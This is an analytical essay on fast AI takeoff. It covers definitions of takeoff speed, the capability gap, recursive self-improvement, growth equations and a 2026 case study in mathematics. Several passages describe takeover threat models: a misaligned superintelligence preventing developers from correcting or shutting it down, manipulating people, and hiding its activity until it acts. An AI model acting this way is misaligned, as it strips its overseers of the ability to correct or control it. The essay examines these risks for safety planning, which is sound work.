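# Planning for a fast AI takeoff: what follows if superintelligence arrives suddenly and can control matter precisely

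## What exactly does the fast takeoff assumption claim?

In writing about AI, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast (or hard) takeoff lasts days, weeks or months, which is too short for governments and companies to respond in their usual way. A slow (or soft) takeoff lasts years or decades, during which people live and work with powerful but less capable systems. The end point is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence* (not his later book of the same title), included creativity, social intuition and wisdom in that range of abilities, along with book learning.

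The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. If this makes AI progress accelerate sharply, the result is an intelligence explosion, but recursive self-improvement can also happen without one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term even when humans still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fizzle out. In that broad sense it is already happening, since AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helps write the code for new AI systems, but this alone does not imply a fast takeoff.

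Speed matters to safety because of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or humanity intend. Developers who discover that a system is misaligned can normally retrain it or switch it off. A fast takeoff leaves them less time to discover the problem, and a system with enough power over the physical world could stop them from correcting it.

### Four claims in one assumption

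Some of the best-known arguments about AI catastrophe assume that superintelligence arrives suddenly, learns almost at once to rearrange matter in fine detail, and does so before anyone else has a comparable system. This picture contains four claims, any of which could be false while the other three are true.

1. The capability gap is large: a superhuman system could do far more than the best humans, judged by results and not by test scores. *How it could fail alone:* one laboratory's AI passes the best scientists in a week and runs atom-precise factories that nobody else has, but everything it invents is something a good human team would have invented a year later.
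2. The crossing from human-level to superhuman is quick. *How it could fail alone:* a national programme with no serious rival needs thirty years to make the crossing, and its system then masters atom-precise manufacture within a month.
3. The system soon gains fine-grained physical control, the ability to arrange matter precisely and at scale without depending on human labour. *How it could fail alone:* one laboratory's system is vastly superhuman after ten days, then waits years while people build its factories and run its experiments.
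4. One system or project does all this before others catch up. *How it could fail alone:* six companies' systems cross in the same fortnight and gain the same physical powers, and none of them can overrule the other five.

The claims depend on one another. A three-month lead matters little if the transition takes ten years, but if it takes three weeks, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. Ord similarly argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. And the further a system surpasses human engineers, the more likely it is to find a way of controlling matter that they have missed. This dependence greatly affects the odds that all the claims are true. Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance should give all of them together about 24 per cent if they are independent, and as much as 70 per cent if they must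 be either all true or all false.

If all four are true, the likely result is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overrule everyone else. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that a country six months ahead in AI would probably have such an advantage if those six months translated into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a passage in which Bostrom says that, without extensive collaboration beforehand, a single project would probably go through the transition alone and gain this advantage. Hanson doubts that one project could so quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

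The holder of the advantage could be the developers, if the system does what they want, or the system itself, if it does not. Bostrom points out in his essay that a superintelligence would also be very good at strategy and at manipulating people, so it may not need physical control. But if it has to act through people, they have some chance to refuse. Having the advantage also doesn't mean using it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment of AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) argued that a system could have absolute physical power without ruling anyone as a human dictator would.

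### How fast is fast?

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) measures the speed of a takeoff by the time between the first machine with human-level general intelligence and the first radically superintelligent one. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but didn't rule out a slow one. People have since used "fast takeoff" more loosely. In the view Cotra describes as the classic fast takeoff, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman "within months", which Bostrom would have called moderate.

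Nobody can say exactly when to start or stop this clock. Cotra calls both "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level) and "superintelligence" very slippery terms. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a test that uses only economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should similarly come before a two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling arrives without a complete four-year doubling before it.

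Even a "slow" takeoff would seem fast to most people living through it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the argument between the two men, puts the current doubling time of world output at about 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, searched history for growth that would count as fast on this kind of test. He looked for times when the world economy doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Finding only two gives some support, though not much, for expecting gradual acceleration. Records from those millennia are sparse, and the earlier case coincides with the beginning of agriculture,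 the kind of transformation people have in mind when they ask what AI will do.

The two definitions can classify the same takeoff differently. In one imagined timeline, AI systems that are good at many jobs, but well short of matching a capable human across the board, begin to spread through the economy in January 2030. World output doubles by the end of 2033. On 10 January 2034, a laboratory completes the first system that matches capable humans at everything. The system starts work on its successor, and by 13 January there is a superintelligence. World output doubles again during 2034. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, because a full four-year doubling came before the first one-year doubling, but fast by Bostrom's, because AI went from human level to superintelligence in three days.

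Both labels fit, because the two tests measure different things. Christiano's asks whether AI will have disrupted the world, and so given warning, before the most powerful systems arrive. Bostrom's measures how long people have to act once human-level AI exists. In the imagined 2034, people have had four years of warning and then have three days to correct their mistakes.

A takeoff can also be slow by Bostrom's measure and fast by Christiano's. This would happen if laboratories took twenty years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, regulators kept AI out of most of the economy throughout, and output then doubled in the year they let it in. Some takeoffs might never show up in output figures. In a written debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that he expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly dies, partly because an AI able to hide most but not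 all of what it is doing would wait before acting (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

Other definitions measure takeoff from an earlier point or by a different quantity. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled takeoff, starts with AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value. He predicts about three years from there to 100 per cent, and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Astral Codex Ten compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous but still terrifying. A takeoff can be gradual and still take only a few years.

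Cotra prefers to measure the speed of progress in physical technology once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On the fast view, superhuman AI needs only months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the same transformation takes years because the feedback loop also needs machines to do the physical work of making AI, all the way down the supply chain. Many sceptics expect a modest speed-up or none. This measure comes closest to what safety planners fear, but it combines the capability gap, the crossing and physical control in one number. A low number could therefore mean that AI is not much cleverer than people, or that it is far cleverer but held back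 by a lack of factories.

### Where the combination came from

The idea that machines might quickly surpass people goes back at least to the early years of the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" follow an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that it would be the last invention people need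 ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument is weaker than his word "unquestionably" suggests. Ord notes that Good assumes the process repeats, with each machine designing the next. Even if it does, the improvements could shrink with each round and the gap could stay modest. The argument sets no timescale, since it would hold even if each new design took ten years. It also doesn't cover control of matter or whether only one machine reaches superintelligence.

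The physical part came from a different field. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, which means building objects with machines that place atoms or molecules one by one. Drexler calls these machines assemblers in *Engines of creation 2.0* (2006), a later edition of the book that made the idea famous. He bases his case for them on the molecular machines inside living cells, what chemists can already synthesise, and the principles of physics. An assembler that can copy itself could make almost anything out of common raw materials, including more assemblers. None of this requires AI, but it gave people thinking about superintelligence a way to get from clever designs to enormous physical power without human factories.

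Yudkowsky combined the two ideas in the scenario he treated as the default in 2001, in which a single "seed" AI, built for self-improvement, becomes superintelligent and then reaches nanotechnology about as quickly as physics allows. The AI would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". In a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained that he chose molecular nanotechnology because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are a ready supply of precise parts from which such machines could copy themselves. He described a path to it that took about a week, but said he was only imagining it, and whether anything like it is feasible is a separate question.

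Bostrom's 2009 essay follows the same pattern. Superintelligence arrives in weeks or hours and could quickly develop technologies such as molecular manufacturing, although he allowed that the transition might be gradual and involve many parties. His 2014 book develops the argument systematically, with separate chapters on the speed of takeoff and decisive strategic advantage, so a reader can accept one and dispute the other. Many people have disputed the argument. *Superintelligence 6* says the case for a relatively fast takeoff is one of the most controversial arguments in the book and is unconvincing as it stands.

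### A forecast or a worst case

People planning for safety have adopted the combination for two reasons, which are easy to confuse because Yudkowsky gave both in the same book. One was that he thought an extremely powerful AI after an ultrarapid takeoff was "actually the most likely scenario".

The other reason was engineering caution. A conservative forecast of a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, but someone designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky drew up a table applying this principle to AI. A cautious futurist assumes that takeoff will last months or years, that an AI must cooperate with humans to survive, and that someone can shut down a faulty first version. A cautious designer of a safe AI assumes that takeoff will last weeks or hours, that the AI has its own nanotechnology, and that the first version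 has to be right. Yudkowsky also considered the stakes. An AI with nanotechnology could affect billions of lives and one that directs traffic a few million, so on strict arithmetic a 0.1 per cent chance of the first should weigh as much as certainty of the second. He said he did not apply such arithmetic strictly, but thought the point roughly held.

*Omnipotence test for AI safety* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the assumption almost purely as a precaution. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI would do harm were it suddenly to know every fact and be able to bring about any outcome, its designers should treat that as a bug now, however unlikely the scenario. Similarly, NASA engineers who learned that a rare alignment of planets would make a rocket explode would fix the program even if the next alignment were a century away. A design that relies on programmers to notice a jump in ability and press a pause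 button fails the test, since the jump might come faster than they can react. A design in which the AI itself detects the jump and pauses until someone approves comes closer to passing.

Different objections apply to fast takeoff as a forecast and as a worst case to plan for. Evidence that takeoff will take a decade counts directly against the forecast. It hardly affects the worst case, because a defender can reply that precautions designed for a fast takeoff would also work in a slow one. A stronger objection to the worst case is the extra effort of planning for it. Yudkowsky conceded in 2001 that assumptions can be so conservative that they make the problem impossible, but he urged designers not to give up too soon, because the extra safety might take less effort than they expect.

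The bridge comparison is also limited because it fits the design of an AI system better than the rest of a safety plan. A design safeguard against sudden omnipotence does little harm if omnipotence never comes, but the other preparations compete for researchers' time. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate, a fast takeoff means that alignment theory must be ready beforehand, without trial and error, for a single developer to use. A slow takeoff leaves time to test weaker systems and involve governments, and it puts the outcome in the hands of many parties, so the effort should go into steering governments and companies. Justifying a focus on fast takeoff therefore requires an estimate of how likely it is, as well as the argument that it is the worst case.

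## How big is the gap between human-level and superhuman AI?

People's guesses about the size of the capability gap tend to determine their guesses about speed and physical power, so we discuss the gap first. Someone who thinks the best humans are already close to the useful limit of intelligence has no reason to expect strange new weapons a month after AI surpasses them, while people who place humans near the bottom of a long scale will expect the AI to keep improving.

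### The case for a large gap

In a 2008 chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky argued that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, because the two men have nearly the same brain. People often put these two men at the ends of the scale, but that range covers only humans, and nothing marks Einstein's level as the maximum.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, adds that human brains are badly suited to much of the work people now do with them. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and humans play chess with a visual system that evolved to spot tigers. There is no known reason why building better minds should become much harder just past the point evolution happened to reach.

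Machines also have advantages that don't depend on a cleverer design. A neuron fires only about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about 100 sequential steps. An ordinary processor in 2013 could perform about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. If people had talked nonstop for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made only about 10¹² remarks. This comparison overstates the processor's advantage, because each of its steps is only a simple operation such as a multiplication. Yudkowsky himself expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, and notes that humans are the dominant species without having the fastest neurons.

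Copying and memory may matter more. Each new scientist needs years of schooling, whereas a laboratory can copy a trained AI in full, skills included, and move it onto more hardware as it buys more. Yudkowsky's illustration is a chess game of 1999 between Garry Kasparov and "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, and Kasparov still won, after four months and 62 moves. Its members could pool their suggestions but not their skill. (Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, and conceded that this weakens the example a good deal.)

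How much it helps to run many copies of an AI depends on why adding scientists speeds up human science so little. Yudkowsky thinks the main causes are bureaucracy and the way people work in groups, which a single AI spread over many machines might avoid. But discoveries may have to come one after another, or problems may get harder as fast as fields grow. He admits that in that case, adding copies of an AI would not speed up research much more than adding human scientists does.

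### What the chimpanzee comparison can support

The best-known argument for a large gap compares humans with chimpanzees. A few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, and the human brain looks much like a chimpanzee's, scaled up about four times with some adjustments. Yet only humans have been to the Moon. If such a modest change made so much difference, another modest change might do the same.

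Most of the improvement from ape to human intelligence must have been in how the brain works, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that size alone explains the improvement. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger ape brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. But the difference in size does show that the improvement didn't need a hundred times more hardware, which counts against the idea that every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power.

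He then infers from the growth of human brains that better design made additional brain tissue more worth having. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking brought little benefit, the species should evolve a smaller brain that uses less energy, but brains grew. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, cheaper lighting can increase people's total spending on light.

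As Yudkowsky says, the inference gets the direction right but gives almost no idea of the amount. It also combines two links, from a bigger brain to better thinking and from better thinking to more surviving children, and the fossils show only their combined effect. If mates preferred whoever seemed cleverest, a tiny gain in cleverness could have led to many more children, but no such preference would help an AI design a better chip. Differences among living people don't help much in estimating the amount either. Brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could explain part of that. The mathematician John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people ever, had a head of roughly ordinary size.

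Finally, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement were much harder than the one before, we would expect the second step to have taken longer. A critic can answer that natural selection on brains must have been far stronger in the later period, which would hide the rising difficulty. Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. If a mutation raises its bearers' fitness by a fraction *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*.

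In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If the gains from each mutation had become very small, the evolution of the brain would have almost stopped, but it didn't.

This is a decent argument that intelligence did not become much harder to increase on the way from ape to human. It is much weaker evidence about the disputed range above humans, because further gains could become harder past a certain level. The biology removes one reason to expect a small gap, but showing that the gap is large requires further support.

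### Was it brains or culture?

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question on Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that humans came to dominate because they can pass on what they learn. In his view, people could reach the Moon because of tools and methods that had accumulated over thousands of years and were spread across billions of people, and one human brain contributes very little to that stock. If he is right, a new AI should be compared with the whole of civilisation, and one that is cleverer than any single person would still be far from matching it.

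Yudkowsky's 2013 report states a strong version of this objection. Language and writing may have been a threshold that a species crosses once. Going from no sharing of knowledge to 1 per cent of perfect sharing could bring a larger gain than going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees would then come from a gain that a still better brain could not repeat.

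He answers that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. People share knowledge through slow speech and years of teaching, while AI systems could pass whole skills to one another. The printing press also seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, which would be odd if writing had already provided most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. He readily accepts that the human lineage crossed some big thresholds, but he finds it very hard to believe that none remain.

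Hanson's point seriously weakens the chimpanzee argument. The more we credit the Moon landing to culture, the less we can credit it to the brain, so the comparison is no longer evidence that a bit more brainpower would bring another leap. His point weakens the conclusion less, because if the power comes from sharing knowledge, machines that share it perfectly have an obvious advantage. Developers also now train AI models on a large part of what humanity has written, so a new system starts with much of the knowledge that Hanson expected it to need a whole economy to build up. It lacks whatever people never wrote down, such as the knack of getting a particular machine to work, and that may be a lot.

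Paul Christiano raises a different objection. He argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and breeding, not for invention or science, so it missed easy improvements in those abilities. When a few of those improvements became useful, the result looked like a jump. AI developers work directly on the abilities they want and make the easy improvements as they go. Similarly, a firm that has never tried to sell abroad might double its sales by translating its website, but a firm that has had an export department for ten years won't find such an easy gain. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021 without agreeing. Christiano expected clumsy versions of each ability to come well before the impressive ones, while Yudkowsky still thought the important step could be abrupt.

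Christiano argues against sudden jumps in ability, but a gap can be enormous even if AI crosses it in small steps. His argument is also strongest for abilities that developers measure and pay for, such as programming. In abilities nobody has tried to develop, such as running a large secret operation, AI is more like the chimpanzee and could still surprise people.

### Limits on any mind

Some things can't be done at any level of intelligence, and many problems in computer science get exponentially harder as they get bigger. Yudkowsky uses the term "intelligence fizzle" for a scenario in which intelligence works that way. An amount of thinking *w* would produce an improvement of only log(*w*), so millions of von Neumanns would get little more done than one. A million units of thinking would yield about 13.8 units of improvement, and adding those to the original million would raise the yield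 by only about 0.00001.

The history of the brain is evidence against this as a general rule, since a fourfold increase in size was enough. The exponential results also mostly concern exact answers to the worst cases. A delivery company, for example, can use a good route even if it isn't the shortest.

Chaos sets another limit, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system such as the weather. If errors double every two days, measuring the air a thousand times more precisely adds about 20 days of useful forecast, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds about 40. Greater intelligence can't remove this limit, but a planner doesn't always need long forecasts. A driver who can't predict every gust of wind can still stay on the road by correcting the steering.

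Missing data would also limit a superintelligence. If two theories fit all the existing data, even a perfect reasoner has to wait for more before it can tell which is right. Yudkowsky grants that a superintelligence dropped into the thirteenth century, with no other knowledge of physics or chemistry, might need a while to build advanced tools. He thinks a lack of data would slow it much less in the modern world, which has scientific instruments and large stores of data. The time needed for new experiments matters most for physical control.

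None of these limits is just above human level. They suggest that the gap will vary by field and be widest in work that consists entirely of thinking.

### How long machines took to pass us

In several fields, machines have moved through the range of human ability more slowly than we'd expect if that range were narrow and machines improved steadily. A chess program called Mac Hack entered amateur tournaments in 1967, and it took another 30 years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, a program beat a complete beginner in the late 1960s, but nearly half a century passed before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. The last part of that progress was fast, since AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, a much weaker professional, only five months earlier.

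AI overtook people much faster at recognising objects in photographs. On ImageNet, a standard test that allows five guesses per picture, the best system of 2012 got about 16 per cent of pictures wrong. One person with some practice got about 12 per cent wrong, and another who had practised a lot got about 5 per cent wrong. By early 2015 a Microsoft system was below 5 per cent, so AI had passed both people within about three years.

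The chess and Go figures are evidence against the idea that human ability spans a narrow band, at least for single skills. Programmers took decades to get machines from the level of a club player to that of a champion. But the crossing time depends on the pace of progress as well as the width of the range, and far more money and computing power goes into AI now than in 1970. The crossing time also doesn't show how far machines go afterwards. In both games they went so far past the best humans that, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, there is no longer any point in holding contests between them.

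### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the most important new case, because it is open-ended and the best humans had worked on its problems for so long. Late in 2024, AI models still had trouble with exercises from the exams that British pupils sit at 16, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils. Four years earlier, Christiano had given about an 8 per cent chance of AI winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. The outcome surprised both of them, and it favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one.

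By the middle of 2026, Abhishek Saha, a mathematician in London, had written in a post that the best models were at least equal to a solid PhD student in his own area (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, told Sky News that AI had gone within the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax. On 6 October, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. On 20 November, 16 months after the school contest, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are spaced and had been open since 1859.

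The best measure of the whole wave is *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were solved within six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. At an annual rate, the pace was more than 68 times the average of those 34 years and 16 times that of the best year. In Cotra's terms, mathematics in late 2026 was getting several dozen years of progress per calendar year, at least on its famous problems.

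djbinder finds no evidence that AI is only good at finding counterexamples, where a machine can try one candidate after another. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share in OpenAI's release, where 78 of the 372 problems, about a fifth, were counterexamples.

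A better objection is that AI solved the problems that happened to be easy for it. OpenAI had posed about 4,000, and Leech and colleagues report that 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions. That is about 6 per cent of the problems posed. The company did not release data on which problems its model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so nobody outside can tell whether the failures have something in common. But the Riemann hypothesis weakens the objection. People had called it the hardest prize for decades, so nobody can have picked it after the fact for being easy. A week before the proof, forecasters expected it to remain unsolved until 2035, according to thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

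So far, AI looks more like it is doing the old kind of mathematics much faster than doing a new kind. OpenAI's October release included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis that few people had thought possible on its own. Leech and colleagues found little in it that was original, and the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods work together. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, extended an approach by two human mathematicians. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May, people adapted its technique to disprove another within a week. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof suggests the opposite. He says he steered the work to the right setting, and that Claude then left him far behind.

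Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a typical result in the October release took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Navier–Stokes cost at least $15 million, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. That is more than ten thousand times as much, which shows that some problems are much harder than others for machines too. But it is weak evidence that the difficulty of search will keep AI near human level, because the cheaper results already include problems that had defeated experts for decades.

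All this makes it very hard to maintain that the best human thinkers are near the top of what is possible. In mathematics, where they had tried as hard as they could, a large gap opened between them and AI within a year. But mathematics was always the most likely field for this to happen in. In 2013 Yudkowsky had already identified theoretical mathematics as the field that depends only on how fast people think. A computer can also check a proof automatically, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts without asking a human which ones worked.

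Much therefore depends on how many other fields are like this. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, reacted to the Riemann proof by saying that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including AI research. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* calls the results in physics mixed and mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. People have failed at that for much longer, so the example is weak evidence. The more general point, that an experiment has to decide between theories that disagree, is stronger.

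The October results haven't changed much outside mathematics yet either. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of them, although he had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas. Reaching that understanding could become the obstacle. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026), a mathematician at the University of Toronto, describes a scenario in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress still stalls. He doesn't predict this, but the scenario is coherent, and it shows that AI could far surpass humans at solving problems without the field achieving correspondingly more.

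### Why "human level" is a zone

AI reaches human level at different abilities at different times, so there was no single year in which it reached human level overall, and there won't be one. Machines passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s, at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at solving famous open problems in 2026. They still lag at much ordinary physical work. Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, for example, though he thinks that the great AI transformation has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed".

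The size of the gap depends on what "human level" means. If it means matching a capable adult at everything, the first system to qualify will already be far beyond people in mathematics and many other things, and the remaining distance to superintelligence may be short. If it means matching a typical adult at most written work, AI passed that point some time ago, and the distance from there to superintelligence is long, though AI has already covered part of it. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the gap is large.

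AI also speeds up some parts of a single job much more than others. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, reports being only about 50 per cent more productive at mathematics with AI, even though it often does in minutes what used to take hours. Choosing what to prove, reorganising the argument and understanding it still take time. If AI did a third of someone's work instantly and left the rest unchanged, their output would rise by half, and making the AI better at that third would not raise it further. Further gains would require AI to take over the slow parts as well, or people to leave themselves out of the process.

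For the same reason, a score on an index can't measure the capability gap. Such indexes combine the results of many tests into one number, which shows which system is better at the tests. In chess, a rating lead of 400 points means that a player should score about 10 points out of 11 against the opponent, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. The rating doesn't measure how useful that advantage is. Chess programs are rated hundreds of points above the world champion, and this lead has given them no power, but a lead of the same size in finding software flaws could be very valuable.

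Even within mathematics, some solved problems matter more than others. For this reason, the research group Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' judgement to sort the open problems in its benchmark into tiers of significance, according to its *About FrontierMath*. Working out what results a score implies is even harder outside mathematics. A small rise in a score can matter enormously if it removes the last step that needed a human, while a large rise can matter very little if the work is waiting for a laboratory. Extrapolating a rising index to predict a date for superintelligence skips this step, and most of the disagreement about the size of the gap is about what results higher scores would bring.

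## How could the crossing take only months?

AI can cross a large capability gap in months only if progress becomes much faster than it has been. Recursive self-improvement could speed it up that much through a feedback loop in which better AI adds to the workforce that does AI research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They concentrate on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind AI, because a laboratory can use a better program almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

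The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, and AI could add millions. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes AI that matches expert researchers and needs no more computing power than today's systems. It also doesn't account for duplicated ideas, which could make 20 million AI researchers far less useful than the same number of people thinking independently.

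### The growth equation

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, for example the amount of useful work that a given set of chips can do with it. The simplest equation for the loop is

dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side is how fast *A* is rising at time *t*. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, so doubling it makes everything happen twice as fast. The exponent *p* measures how strongly better AI speeds up its own improvement.

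If *p* is 0, better AI doesn't help and *A* rises in a straight line. If *p* is between 0 and 1, better AI helps, but each doubling of *A* takes longer than the last. If *p* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *A* reaches infinity on a definite date. On a graph, the curve gets steeper as it approaches a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote.

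Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects *A* to actually become infinite. An exponential equation is useful for describing bacteria multiplying in a dish, even though it stops fitting when they run out of food. The important question for AI is how far it would get before its growth equation stopped fitting.

The equation comes out of a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

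dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, so if λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above 0 makes each doubling of *A* take longer than the last.

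AI changes this because the researchers are themselves software. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so the amount of labour is *C* × *A*. Putting this in place of *L* gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Since *C* is fixed, this is the simple equation with *p* = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the extra difficulty of the next.

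### A runaway on paper

If *p* is 1.5, for example, each doubling of *A* raises its percentage growth rate by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. If the first takes six months, the second takes 4.2 months and the third takes three. The tenth takes eight days and the twentieth about six hours. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 20 months.

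The date depends heavily on *p*. With the same first doubling and a *p* of 1.1, the runaway would come after seven and a half years, and with a *p* of 1 or less it would never come.

The example is unrealistic because its twentieth doubling would require a laboratory to design a better system, train it, test it and set it to work on the next one in six hours. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as though each minute's progress sped up the next minute's. In reality, each AI system needs some time, called the generation time, to produce its improved successor and put it to work.

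The table shows software quality as a multiple of its starting value if *p* and *k* stay the same but improvements are added to the research effort only once a month or once every six months.

| Months | Steady doubling every 6 months | *p* = 1.5, continuous | *p* = 1.5, new system monthly | *p* = 1.5, new system every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
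| 18 | 8 | 68 | 20 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 1,800 | 43 | 5.4 |
| 24 | 16 | (runaway) | 720 | 13 |

With a new system every month, the runaway disappears, because only a limited number of generations can come before any given date and each adds a limited amount. AI still improves 720-fold in two years. With a new system every six months, AI is slightly behind plain exponential growth after two years and overtakes it only in the thirtieth month. The same *p* can therefore lead to an emergency or to several years of fairly ordinary progress, depending on how often new systems arrive.

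### Why generation time is decisive

Ord proves more generally that a runaway to infinity requires capability to keep growing without limit and generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. They fit if each generation takes half as long as the last, but not if the times fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because that sum grows for ever.

A system must meet both conditions to run away, however well it does on one of them. Ord imagines a system that multiplies its capability by an enormous factor, 2^*A*, in every generation but never runs away, because its generation times fall only as 1/*n*. Another system runs away even though it adds only 1/*n* to its capability in the *n*th generation, because its generation times fall slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01.

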